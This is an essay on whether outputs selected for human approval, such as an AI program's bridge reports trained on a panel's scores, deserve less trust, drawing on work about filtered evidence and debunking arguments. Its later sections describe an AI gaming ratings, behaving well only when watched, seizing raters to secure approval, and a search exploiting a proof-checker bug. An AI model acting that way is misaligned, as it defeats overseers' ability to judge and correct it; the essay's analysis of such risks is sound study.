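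Both verdicts are plausible, because the two audiences rely on different things. The scientist's colleagues need a sound theory and sound evidence, and they get both. The voters need an argument for protecting the environment, but they also need someone who will act on it, and a politician who doesn't care may drop the subject once she is in office. Her indifference is a good reason to doubt what she will do, though not what she argued.

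Klenk's own test doesn't clearly count the politician as a manipulator. He suggests that a manipulator would have used the same method even if it hadn't revealed any reasons. But if these voters respond only to good arguments, she wouldn't have used bad ones, because she would have lost the election. She differs from an honest campaigner in that revealing reasons is never her final aim, as Klenk also says. A trained program may have no final aims, in which case this difference disappears. We can still ask whether its reports would have been different if the facts had been different, and they would have been with the engineers on the panel.

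In this case, nothing is wrong with the output. Frankfurt could agree, since a perfect counterfeit lacks only authenticity. The philosopher G. A. Cohen goes further in *Deeper into Bullshit*, his 2002 reply to Frankfurt. In the sense of the word that interests him, a true statement can't be bullshit, however indifferent the speaker was to the truth.

The owner may still wrong the council by letting it believe that an engineer wrote the report and will answer for it. That is deception, however good the figures are. But it is hard to see what wrong remains if the owner is open about the process and the council can find out how reliable it is. Klenk thinks that manipulators treat people like automata that sometimes happen to run on reasons. However, a report that sets out correct calculations gives its readers reasons, and this one was selected because its calculations were correct.

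### Blame and doubt

People can be to blame for a process even when its outputs are trustworthy. An owner who never tried to find out whether the panel could recognise a sound report has behaved badly, even if the panel happened to be excellent engineers. Conversely, nobody did anything wrong in collecting the dragonfly photographs, but anyone who runs an ordinary classifier on them should expect mistakes. Good motives don't guarantee truth either. Cova mentions believers in astrology who sincerely want their claims to be true but are still talking bullshit.

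Motives may matter more for the parts of a job that nobody inspects. Frankfurt quotes lines by Longfellow about builders who took the greatest care over "each minute and unseen part" because the gods were everywhere. The engineers on the panel check the loads, so training improves the program's load figures. If they never check whether a report considers flood damage to the foundations, training doesn't push the program to consider it. The program may still do so if what it learned about loads carries over, and a conscientious engineer may forget. But the engineer has a reason to look at the foundations even if nobody will check. A councillor who knows how the program was trained can rely on its load figures, but should ask somebody else about the foundations.

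## The case for judging only what the output says

A councillor who could inspect the foundations personally would not need to ask how anyone trained the program. Supporters of judging by content alone generalise from this. They argue that the two identical bridge reports are either both true or both false, and that nothing about a panel of readers can change whether the bridge will hold a lorry. On this view, someone who rejects the favourite because a panel liked it is no longer assessing what the report says about the bridge.

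### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks call it the *genetic fallacy* to judge whether a belief is true by how it came about. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, sets out the textbook reasoning. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it, and whether it came from eyesight or a blow to the head. In one of his examples, which involves selection for approval, a politician takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that her constituents wouldn't elect her otherwise. It would be a fallacy to conclude from this that her position is wrong, and equally fallacious to conclude that it was right if it had hurt her campaign and she had taken it anyway.

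Klement still thinks that some reasoning from origins is sound. Looking at a nearby cat in daylight is a reliable way to tell where it is, so a belief formed that way is probably true. It is harder to argue from a belief's origin that the belief is false. If we learn that someone got an answer from a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random replies to yes-or-no questions, we lose a reason to believe the answer. But the toy is right half the time, so we gain no reason to believe the opposite. We would gain one only if the answer came from what Klement calls an "anti-reliable" process, which produces falsehoods much more often than truths. He thinks such processes are rare.

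Filtering the dragonfly photographs left ones that an ordinary classifier would almost certainly get wrong, but selection for approval needn't have so strong an effect. In the example of the thousand drafts, most of the accepted reports were correct even after training, so they weren't suspect if "suspect" means "probably false". They were only less trustworthy than a reader would guess from the reviewer's verdicts.

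Even a very poor origin can stop mattering once there is enough evidence for an idea. The chemist August Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky points out that chemists now have so much experimental evidence for the ring that it wouldn't matter if the idea had come from a fraudulent spiritualist. When the evidence is thinner, he thinks people should consider an idea's origin.

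Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes testimony from argument. A liar's testimony deserves little trust, but a liar's argument is as valid as it would be from anyone else. A report on a bridge usually contains both. "The beam can carry 40 tonnes and the lorry weighs 30, so the beam will hold" is an argument. "We drilled into the north pier and found sound concrete" is testimony, so a reader who wasn't there has to consider who is making the claim.

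### When an argument makes its source irrelevant

Yudkowsky makes the positive case in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Barry, a famous geologist, and Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, each make a surprising claim about rocks. A sensible listener believes Barry and doubts Charles. Then both present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. Barry's fame now counts for very little, because it mattered as a sign that good arguments probably existed, and the listener can now judge the arguments directly.

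In the language of probability, the argument *screens off* the authority: once the listener knows the argument, learning who made it changes no probability that matters. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10 per cent of the night. While it is running, the pavement is slippery 90 per cent of the time. Somebody who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Somebody who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90 per cent, and should still say 90 per cent after learning that it is night. For outputs, the corresponding claim is

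$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{content}, \text{origin}) = P(\text{true} \mid \text{content})$$

The panel seems to fit this equation well. Its members never visited the bridge and had only the text to judge by, so anything they noticed, the councillor can notice too. A councillor who took in everything in the text would learn nothing more about the bridge from the panel's approval, so that approval couldn't count against the report.

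Few councillors could take in everything, though, and Yudkowsky says the listener has to know enough to follow the technical arguments, "otherwise they're just impressive noises". He also concedes that authority always matters somewhat in practice, because an expert is more likely to have heard of any counterevidence. Hearing the evidence a weaker authority considered doesn't make up for what that person didn't know. The equation therefore holds only if the reader can evaluate every part of the text and the text contains everything relevant to the question.

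### Proofs that anyone can check

Mathematics comes closest to meeting both requirements. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, calls a proof *transferable* if a relevant expert can become convinced of its conclusion just by considering the steps. With such a proof, "nothing about the method by which the propositions were generated is essential", so an expert can learn from it even while distrusting its author.

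Easwaran contrasts this with a randomised test for prime numbers. To find out whether a large number is prime, a mathematician picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. If the large number isn't prime, the calculation will show this for at least three-quarters of the smaller numbers. The chance that ten random picks all fail to show it is therefore at most $(1/4)^{10}$, or less than one in a million.

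Suppose a stranger sends a mathematician ten picks, none of which exposes the number. The mathematician can repeat every calculation, find them all correct and still not know whether the number is prime, because the stranger may have tried hundreds of picks and sent only the ten that exposed nothing. An honest stranger could have sent the same list, and the mathematician can't tell from it how the picks were chosen. On Easwaran's account, this is why mathematicians don't accept such tests as proofs, even though the chance of error can be far smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long ordinary proof.

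Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. Cook points out in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean version when it announced a proof that settled a long-standing question about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Anyone who has that version doesn't need to ask how many attempts the AI discarded or whether its training rewarded it for pleasing people, because neither affects whether the proof is valid.

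The reader still has to check what the proof proves. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that a language model may rewrite a theorem as something easier and prove that instead. Rute (2025), on a forum for Lean users, notes that a proof may rely on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and that every extra axiom makes the proof much harder to trust. But these are questions about content, and an expert can settle them by reading.

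The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026 the researcher Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that passed Lean's checks. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. The developers released a fix an hour after they received a report of the bug, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could have used the bug to get any theorem accepted. A separate checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

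A mathematician trying to prove something is very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident. A search that keeps whatever the checker accepts might find one, particularly if the theorem is false and so has no valid proof. A reader who knows that a proof came from such a search therefore has some reason to run a second checker. Still, a computer-checked proof comes very close to satisfying the equation, and most outputs don't. A councillor could verify every sentence in a persuasive summary of the evidence about a bridge and still not know what the author had left out.

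### Three heads out of ten

LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. Yudkowsky's example is a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave facts out. For example, the arguer can point out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If buyers take every such fact at face value, an arguer with enough facts to choose from can make them believe almost anything.

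Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) illustrates the problem with a biased coin. There is an equal chance that the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully says that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

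Let *r* be the chance that the speaker would say this if the coin favours heads, divided by the chance if it favours tails. Since both kinds of coin were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the coin favours heads is *r*/(1 + *r*).

Suppose the speaker decided before the first flip to report on flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed. Then the listener has learned the results of three ordinary flips:

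$$r = \frac{(2/3)^3}{(1/3)^3} = 8, \qquad P(\text{favours heads}) = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89$$

If the speaker's rule is to list every head, the same sentence also reveals that the other seven flips were tails:

$$r = \frac{(2/3)^3(1/3)^7}{(1/3)^3(2/3)^7} = \frac{2^3}{2^7} = \frac{1}{16}, \qquad P(\text{favours heads}) = \frac{1}{17} \approx 0.06$$

A speaker who wants to make the coin look as if it favours heads might instead name three heads, chosen at random, whenever there are at least three, and otherwise say nothing. Ten flips contain 120 possible sets of three, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be the one the speaker names, whichever way the coin is biased. The factor of 1/120 therefore cancels, and *r* depends only on how often each coin produces at least three heads. It is easier to calculate how often each produces fewer, by adding the chances of no heads, one head (in any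 of 10 positions) and two heads (in any of 45 pairs of positions):

$$P(\text{fewer than 3} \mid \text{favours heads}) = \frac{1 + 10\cdot 2 + 45\cdot 4}{3^{10}} = \frac{201}{59{,}049} \approx 0.003$$

$$P(\text{fewer than 3} \mid \text{favours tails}) = \frac{2^{10} + 10\cdot 2^9 + 45\cdot 2^8}{3^{10}} = \frac{17{,}664}{59{,}049} \approx 0.299$$

Subtracting each from 1 gives

$$r \approx \frac{0.997}{0.701} \approx 1.42, \qquad P(\text{favours heads}) \approx \frac{1.42}{2.42} \approx 0.59$$

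The same true sentence supports a probability of 89, 6 or 59 per cent, depending on the speaker. A listener who knew the last speaker's rule would learn more from silence, which would lower the probability to about 1 per cent.

Someone who could see all ten flips wouldn't need to know the speaker's rule, because the probability would depend only on the number of heads. With exactly three heads, it would be 1/17 whoever was speaking. The flips screen off the rule in this case because they include all the relevant content. The rule matters only to someone who has to guess the seven missing flips.

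*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses the exact condition for ignoring the speaker's rule, which statisticians call *coarsening at random*. A listener can take an accurate report at face value only if the speaker was equally likely to make it in every situation where it would be true. A speaker who always reports on flips 4, 6 and 9 meets this condition, because whenever those three are heads the speaker is certain to say so. A speaker who names three heads at random fails it, because the chance of naming 4, 6 and 9 depends on the other flips. The speaker is certain to name them if they are the only heads, but has one chance in four if there is a fourth head and one in 120 if all ten flips are heads.

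Grünwald and Halpern show that the condition rarely holds. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which no speaker could meet it. The speaker rolls a die and must truthfully say either "one to four" or "three to six". A listener who considers only the content will put the chance of a 3 or a 4 at one-half after either statement. But a 3 or a 4 comes up only a third of the time, so the listener will overestimate that chance on average, however the speaker chooses between the statements.

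### How much a clever argument is worth

Listeners can still learn from people who are paid to persuade them, because convincing arguments are usually harder to find for false claims than for true ones. If someone hired to argue that the accused is guilty produces ten named witnesses and film from several security cameras, that is strong evidence, provided it checks out. If the best they can offer is that the accused once got into a fight at school, the listener should probably become less confident that the accused is guilty.

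Yudkowsky also warns against using "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss whatever is unwelcome. People who already know a subject well, including the best arguments for their own side, have no reason to suppose that an opponent is hiding more facts that support it, so they can take the opponent's evidence at face value. He is much more worried about people who are new to a subject and have heard only one side, as the councillor has unless somebody commissions a report arguing the opposite.

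The value of a convincing argument also depends on how many attempts went into it. Suppose a program argues that the bridge is safe. If the bridge really is safe, each draft has a 5 per cent chance of convincing the councillor, and if it isn't, each draft has a 1 per cent chance. The councillor starts at 50 per cent. If the program wrote only one draft and it is convincing, the probability that the bridge is safe rises to 83 per cent. But suppose the program writes many independent drafts and sends a convincing one if it has any:

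| Drafts written | Chance of a convincing draft if the bridge is safe | Chance if it is unsafe | Probability that the bridge is safe, given a convincing draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 81% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 61% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 50% |

With a thousand drafts, the program can almost always find a convincing one, so the councillor learns almost nothing from receiving it. This calculation assumes that the councillor can tell only whether a draft is convincing. If no draft in favour of an unsafe bridge could ever convince the councillor, a convincing one would show that the bridge was safe, however many drafts the program had written. Somebody with a reliable proof checker is in that position.

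Readers therefore need some idea of how easily a false argument could convince them. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* suggests that only very clever people can safely take ideas seriously, because anyone else will have been talked into too many terrible arguments. Someone with that history may be right to discount an argument that seems good. Readers can roughly estimate this risk by answering each question before they read an argument about it, then checking how often arguments for wrong answers change their minds.

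Even a listener who takes all this into account may be unable to do the calculation. In the LessWrong post *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Abram Demski argued that it can be intractable even if the speaker follows a rule so simple that the listener can predict the next statement. Suppose the listener believes that the speaker is honest and knows that the speaker is announcing the consequences of some axioms one by one. The listener should already believe everything the speaker will eventually say. But if the axioms are rich enough, no program can always decide whether a statement follows from them, and therefore whether the speaker will eventually say it. Demski showed that if a listener thinks an honest speaker might be following any rule a computer could carry out, no program can compute consistent beliefs for that listener.

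The coin is much easier, because there are only ten flips and the listener knows the speaker's rule. Demski admitted that he lacked a practical example of the difficulty, and *The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply on the same forum, offers one. Two political camps each contain some honest sources, who report accurately but selectively, and readers don't know which sources are reliable. A reader persuaded by one camp will find most of its sources believable and most of the other camp's unbelievable. To learn the facts, readers need to judge which sources to trust, but they can't do that without already knowing the facts. A councillor choosing between rival consultants could have the same problem.

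These difficulties make it unwise to attach a precise discount to an output just because people selected it for approval. In the coin example, the right answer could be far above or far below one-half, and the councillor usually knows less about the panel than the listener knows about the speaker. The difficulties don't justify taking content at face value, though, because doing so assumes a particular rule for the speaker, usually the wrong one.

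### What a reader learns from origin

Philosophers of science have long disputed whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if somebody built the theory to fit it. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). On his view, only the theory's fit with the evidence and its other support matter, so it makes no difference whether the theory or the evidence came first.

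An example from Patrick Maher suggests why people keep caring whether the prediction or the data came first. Two people write down the same list of results for 100 coin flips. One wrote the whole list before any flips, and the first 99 entries have since proved correct. The other watched 99 flips, copied down the results and added a guess for the last. The flips look random. Since the lists are identical, they make the same prediction about the hundredth flip. But somebody who had seen only one list should trust that prediction far more if the list was written before the flips, because getting 99 flips right by luck is almost impossible and the person who did it presumably has a method that works.

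Marc Lange changed the example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. It then hardly matters who wrote the list, because any reader can see the pattern and continue it. When the list looks random, the reader can't see what connects the entries, so learning that somebody predicted them gives the reader evidence of a connection.

Readers can also learn about their own mistakes from an output's origin. Peter Lipton defended a preference for prediction partly by arguing that scientists are imperfect judges of whether a theory is coherent. They may not notice that somebody has fudged a theory to fit the data, so knowing that its author had the data in advance is a useful warning. Philosophers call this kind of information *higher-order evidence*. Schwarz's *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* describes it as covering the possibilities that people have responded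 badly to their evidence and that they have imperfect information about what their evidence is.

The thousand drafts show how much difference this can make. Suppose a councillor who is exactly as good at finding errors as the reviewer in that example reads one draft and finds nothing wrong. The draft is more than four times as likely to be wrong if the program was trained on the reviewer's verdicts than if it was not, even though the text and the councillor's impression of it could be identical in both cases. A councillor who never missed an error could ignore the program's training, because any draft they passed would be correct.

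So being selected for approval doesn't make a text worse. The panel's choice of the favourite is part of the councillor's evidence, and later evidence can outweigh it. If the councillor discovers that the favourite matches the checked report word for word, the engineer's calculations support both equally, even though the panel chose the favourite because they liked it.

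## The objection that approval and quality mostly coincide

A panel's liking for a report often has much to do with whether the report is right, because most people prefer a sound argument to an unsound one when they can tell the difference. A councillor who discounts the favourite because the panel liked it is assuming otherwise. If people approve of good things largely because they are good, then selecting for approval is mostly selecting for quality, and the panel's choice should make the councillor more confident in the report.

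The suspicion also seems to apply to too much. A publisher accepted the councillor's engineering textbook because reviewers liked the manuscript, and teachers kept it in print by assigning it. Journals choose papers in much the same way. Even the case against trusting what people approve of has spread because readers found it convincing. If selection for approval is a reason for distrust, nearly everything worth reading is suspect, and a councillor seems to learn little from hearing that people selected this report for approval.

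For decades, philosophers have debated a similar case, with natural selection in place of the panel and people's moral beliefs in place of the reports.

### Moral beliefs and natural selection

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that evolution has enormously influenced what people value. People in most cultures think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that being helped is a reason to help in return. Creatures with the opposite tendencies would have left few descendants. Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right whatever anyone thinks, even after reflection. Realists must explain how evolution's influence relates to these independent truths, and Street thinks neither of their options works.

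If evolution shaped our moral beliefs without any relation to moral truth, then relying on them is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. A realist could answer that people have corrected their beliefs by reasoning. Street replies that people can only test moral judgements against other moral judgements. If evolution distorted most of them, reflection amounts to "sorting through contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

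The other option is to say that evolution favoured people who could recognise moral truths. Street calls this the *tracking account* and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that must compete with others. She prefers the *adaptive link account*, on which a judgement such as "help those who help you" spread because it led people to act in ways that helped them reproduce, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot surface. This second account explains the same beliefs without supposing that any of them are true, and she finds it simpler, clearer and more informative.

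That argument against tracking doesn't carry over to every panel. If the panel consists of engineers who recalculate the loads, any explanation of their scores has to mention which figures are correct. The owner of the program can test this by changing a figure in a report and seeing whether its score falls, whereas nobody can change a basic moral truth to see whether people's beliefs follow. Some panels would fail the test. If the score stays the same when the figure changes but rises when someone improves the layout, the panel's approval is unrelated to whether the loads are correct.

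Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain why people's beliefs about value correlate with the independent truths. On his kind of realism, these truths don't cause anything, including the beliefs, and the beliefs don't make them true. He proposes a third factor that accounts for both. If survival is at least somewhat good, then evolution, by favouring beliefs that help creatures survive, will tend to lead them to value things that really are good, even though it never selected for truth. Philosophers call this a pre-established harmony, like that between two clocks that agree because the same person set them, although neither affects the other.

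Enoch's reply assumes that what evolution selected for is itself good. Some outputs fit this pattern. If a panel finds a joke funny, that is much of what makes it a good joke. But a panel's approval does nothing to make the bridge report's load figures correct, so the coincidence objection needs a different third factor there.

Care plausibly explains why approval and quality mostly coincide. A careful engineer tends to get the loads right and to write clearly, so a panel that picks the clearest report will often pick an accurate one without checking any figures. Readers rely on this all the time, but it works less well when the writer can produce clarity without care, as a program can. A search through thousands of drafts for clear writing will turn up clear drafts whether or not care made them clear, and training on the panel's scores will teach the program the easiest way to be clear.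 So selecting for approval can weaken the link that made approval a good guide. Enoch's realist is better off than the panel on this point, because survival doesn't become any less good when evolution selects for it.

In another respect the panel is better off than Enoch, because someone who doubts that clear reports are accurate can check by driving a loaded lorry onto a test span. Enoch's critics point out that evolution would have led people to think survival good whether or not it was, so his explanation starts from one of the beliefs in dispute. He may have no alternative, since any explanation of why moral beliefs are reliable probably has to assume some of them.

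### When a belief's cause is a reason for doubt

G. A. Cohen, the philosopher who replied to Frankfurt, once had a similar worry about himself. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate work. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths about the world, while those from Harvard mostly rejected it, although both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

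In *You just believe that because*, White doubts that a belief's cause is a separate reason for concern. According to Vavova's summary in *Irrelevant Influences* (2016), White argues that Cohen should be troubled because able people disagree with him, and that the story about graduate schools matters only because it reveals this disagreement. White is also wary of requiring people to have independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning. Nobody can supply such grounds for all their reasoning at once, so the requirement leads to scepticism about everything.

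Vavova answers with an imaginary experiment. Volunteers watch a short video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. One volunteer finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. Then she learns by email that half of the videos contained subliminal cues, and that everyone who saw the cues interpreted the data as the cues suggested. She can't reasonably answer that pet therapy works, that she believes it works, and that her video must therefore have had no cues. Her problem doesn't depend on anyone disagreeing with her. Somebody might conceivably have primed the experimenter too, but the experimenter has no evidence of it and needn't worry.

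Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which people should lose confidence whenever they *lack* independent reason to think they are reliable. White objects to this stricter principle too, and Vavova agrees that it leads to scepticism.

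The complaint about textbooks is a good objection to the stricter principle, because a reader who had to distrust everything that rested on approval would have to give up textbooks, journals and most of what they learned at school. On Vavova's principle, reviewers' approval of a textbook isn't by itself evidence of a mistake in it. Readers also learned how far to trust textbooks by using approved ones, so their trust already accounts for the effects of review.

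The councillor also knows that nobody on the panel that picked the favourite could calculate a load, and that the program wrote several thousand drafts. Both facts are independent of what the report says about the bridge, and both make an unnoticed mistake more likely than the councillor's experience of engineers' reports would suggest. Vavova counts overconfidence as a way of being mistaken, so the right response may be a small reduction in confidence. She doesn't think any general rule can determine how large the reduction should be.

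Her principle also helps answer the charge that the suspicion undermines itself. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* attributes to the philosopher Amia Srinivasan the view that debunking arguments, which attack a belief by pointing to its cause, always defeat themselves. Anyone who persuaded readers to reject whatever other readers find persuasive would certainly have this problem. But a reader can accept that approval is sometimes weak evidence and apply this to the case for suspicion too, by considering how likely they would be to notice a flaw in it. Some parts of that case are easy to check, such as Ben-Haim's short proof that the highest estimate tends to be too high, which is valid regardless of how many people like it.

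### Would the panel have kept a bad report?

The objection is right that selected outputs are usually better than unselected ones, as the accepted reports were in the example of the thousand drafts, but they can still be worse than they look. A council that has to adopt one of the program's drafts should take the favourite. But if it is deciding whether to let lorries onto the bridge, it needs to know how likely the favourite is to be wrong, and it can't work that out just from knowing that the favourite is better than the other drafts.

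Robert Nozick proposed a more useful condition in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), that people know something only if they wouldn't have believed it had it been false. Philosophers call this condition *sensitivity*. If a clock has stopped at noon and someone happens to read it at noon, they have a true belief but don't know the time, because they would also have believed it was noon had they looked at ten to twelve. For a selected output, the corresponding question is whether the process would have kept it had it been bad.

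We should imagine a different output here, not a different world. There may be no sense in asking what would have happened if a theorem had been false, since a theorem couldn't have been false. Basic moral truths, if there are any, may be like this too. But we can easily imagine that the program had written a bad proof of the same theorem, or a bad report on the same bridge, and ask whether the judge would have noticed. Researchers can find out by planting errors, as Litvak did with the psychology papers.

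A judge who rejects everything never keeps a bad output, so we also need to know how often the judge keeps good ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{kept})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{kept})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{kept} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The last fraction measures how strong the judge's approval is as evidence. In the example, the odds that a draft is correct start at 4 to 1, and the reviewer approves every correct draft. Before training, the false positive rate is 18 per cent, so approval multiplies the odds by 1/0.18, raising them to about 22 to 1. After training, the rate is 90 per cent, and approval raises the odds only to about 4.4 to 1.

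After training, approval and quality still mostly coincide, since four in five approved drafts are correct. But four in five of all drafts are correct, so the program accounts for almost all of this accuracy and the reviewer's approval adds very little. Showing that most of what people approve of is good doesn't establish that their approval is evidence of quality.

### How strongly people select, and who selects

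Selection for approval can damage human work as well. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath modelled laboratories that differ in how much effort they put into avoiding false results. Careful work takes longer, so careful labs publish less. Labs that publish more are more likely to produce new labs, which copy their methods with small variations. Over many generations, effort falls and false findings multiply, although no lab in the model deliberately cheats. Adding replication studies and penalising labs whose results failed to replicate slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

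This is only a model, but it makes it hard to argue that whatever passes human review must be fine. It also suggests why some outputs may deserve less suspicion than others. The labs in the model deteriorate because journals repeatedly reward publishable results and because the people giving the rewards can't see how much effort went in, and both conditions can be stronger or weaker in other cases.

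A textbook author may write three or four drafts, and an editor may choose among a few dozen manuscripts, but the program wrote thousands of reports, and training would repeat the selection many times more. The judges differ too. Engineers who use a textbook's formulas sometimes discover that one is wrong because a beam they designed with it sags, and they complain to the publisher or switch to another book. The panel scores the program's reports without finding out whether the bridge holds. If its members' own safety depended on the bridge, they would probably ask for someone who could check the figures.

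### Small losses or disaster

Even if approval follows quality closely and ratings are only somewhat biased, people disagree about how much harm the remaining gap could do. Yudkowsky claims that people make systematic errors when they rate an AI's behaviour, and that an AI which perfectly maximised their ratings would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, Eli Tyre presses John Wentworth on this claim. Tyre would expect a reward model with biased ratings to be wrong in some places and people to lose something of value there, and he asks why that should be a catastrophe.

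Wentworth thinks that people's ratings are wildly wrong in many situations, and that a strong search will find those situations. He considers "bias" the wrong word for this because it suggests ratings that are a little off everywhere, which would do little harm. Theme parks offer a mild example. A visitor may spend 95 per cent of the day in queues that make up perhaps 30 per cent of the memory, so ratings collected afterwards will favour parks with thrilling rides and terrible queues. A reader of the dialogue gives a more serious example. Most people, if asked how much they would spend to save one child from leukaemia, will say that there is no limit. That answer is harmless in conversation but would be ruinous if a powerful AI acted on it.

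Tyre points out that a merely imprecise measure can do damage too. At twenty he tried to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and drifted towards easy books. But he is more hopeful about a measure based on a huge number of examples. If people label a trillion scenes as happy or not, the AI might learn a concept that is still vague but includes everything they care about. It might make the happy people computer simulations, which he wouldn't mind. He would be horrified if it made puppets that went through the motions of having fun but felt nothing, and he hopes that with enough examples it would learn that this difference matters.

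But more examples help only with differences that the raters can see. If they can't tell a happy person from one of Armstrong's puppets, they will give both the same label, however many scenes they look at.

Wentworth expects the AI to understand happiness roughly as people do, but to pursue something else. Whenever making people happy conflicts with getting high ratings during training, pursuing the ratings brings more reward, so the AI learns to do that. Once it is powerful enough, it might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button, or fill the ratings database with thumbs-up. Tyre objects that raters would heavily penalise anything like this in training. Wentworth replies that an AI that understood its training accurately would know when the people it could seize were simulated. It would leave them alone because the real raters were watching and would give it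 low ratings, but it would seize the real raters when it got the chance, to secure high ratings.

Tyre objects that an AI might learn simple aversions, such as an aversion to hurting people, long before it can model its raters, and that some of these might last. Wentworth thinks that the more general an AI's intelligence is, the less such instincts will guide it, but he grants that this depends on how AI becomes powerful. By the end, Tyre understands the argument and half accepts it, but he doubts that anyone can predict much about superintelligence by reasoning this way.

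The two sides are partly talking about different systems. A program that can only submit bridge reports can't seize the panel. At worst it finds the report that misleads the panel most, and the harm is limited to the consequences of the decision based on that report, which could include a collapsed bridge. The disasters Wentworth describes require an AI that acts in the world and has made high ratings its goal. Even if approval and quality mostly coincide, that gives little protection against such an AI, because it would look for the exceptions. For less extreme systems, much depends on how common very large errors are compared with very high quality, which is a mathematical question.

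### Where nobody has the answer

All of this assumes that a judge can be wrong about quality. With a moral argument or a long-range plan, it may be unclear what quality is, apart from somebody's approval. Suppose the panel is choosing a colour for the bridge, and its members are the people who will have to look at it. A colour is a good choice mostly because they like it, so it would be odd to complain that they had selected it for approval and not for quality.

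Even so, approval can be mistaken by the standard of later approval. The residents may be sick of the colour within a month. Street describes a similar view about reasons for action, on which a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so in *reflective equilibrium*, meaning after adjusting their judgements until these fitted together. On that view, truths about reasons all depend on what people would think on reflection, but somebody can still approve today of a plan they would reject if they thought about it properly. "Selected for quality" then means selected by the verdict people would reach on reflection, and the judging error is the difference between that verdict and the one actually used to select the plan.

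Nobody can observe the verdict of perfect reflection, but people can get part of the way with a *held-out judgement*, a verdict that played no part in selecting the output. They don't need to know the right answers to do this. Suppose the panel scores the favourite three points above the average draft. The council then shows a second group the favourite mixed with randomly drawn drafts, without saying which is which. If the second group also puts the favourite three points ahead, the first panel's lead wasn't just luck or a private taste. If the second group puts it one point ahead, then as far as that group can tell, selection produced one point of quality and two points of appearance.

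The comparison is useful only to the extent that the judges differ. Suppose a second reviewer, who is as likely as the first to catch each kind of error, reads the accepted drafts from the example. An engineer also reads them and catches nine in ten errors of either kind. Neither rejects any correct drafts.

| Share of accepted drafts that | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| are wrong | 4.3% | 18.4% |
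| the second reviewer rejects | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| the engineer rejects | 3.9% | 16.5% |

The second reviewer rejects slightly fewer drafts after training, so a council that relied on this reviewer would wrongly conclude that the accepted drafts had become more reliable. The second reviewer played no part in the selection, but misses the same kind of error as the reviewer who did, and training shifted the drafts' errors toward that kind. The main weakness of held-out judgement is that an error that fools one judge often fools others.

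The council has good reason to believe the engineer, because people have compared engineers' verdicts with bridges that stood or fell, but there is no such record for moral arguments. If two judges disagree about a moral argument and the question has a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't reveal which. This is the problem of contaminated tools again. Vavova's principle doesn't help in the extreme case either. She imagines a Cohen whose every belief rests on the disputed distinction, so setting it aside would leave him nothing to judge it with. Her principle doesn't require him to give the distinction up, but he can't find out whether he should.

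In most disputes people have more to work with than that, because they can often agree that one judge is better placed than another before they know what either will conclude. One judge may have had a week instead of ten minutes, or may have seen the records of how the program produced the argument. It also helps if judges write down their own answers before they read the output, when it can't yet have persuaded them. These checks wouldn't expose a siren world, which becomes more attractive the longer people study it, but they would catch an argument that works mainly on people in a hurry, such as a panel with thousands of reports to score.

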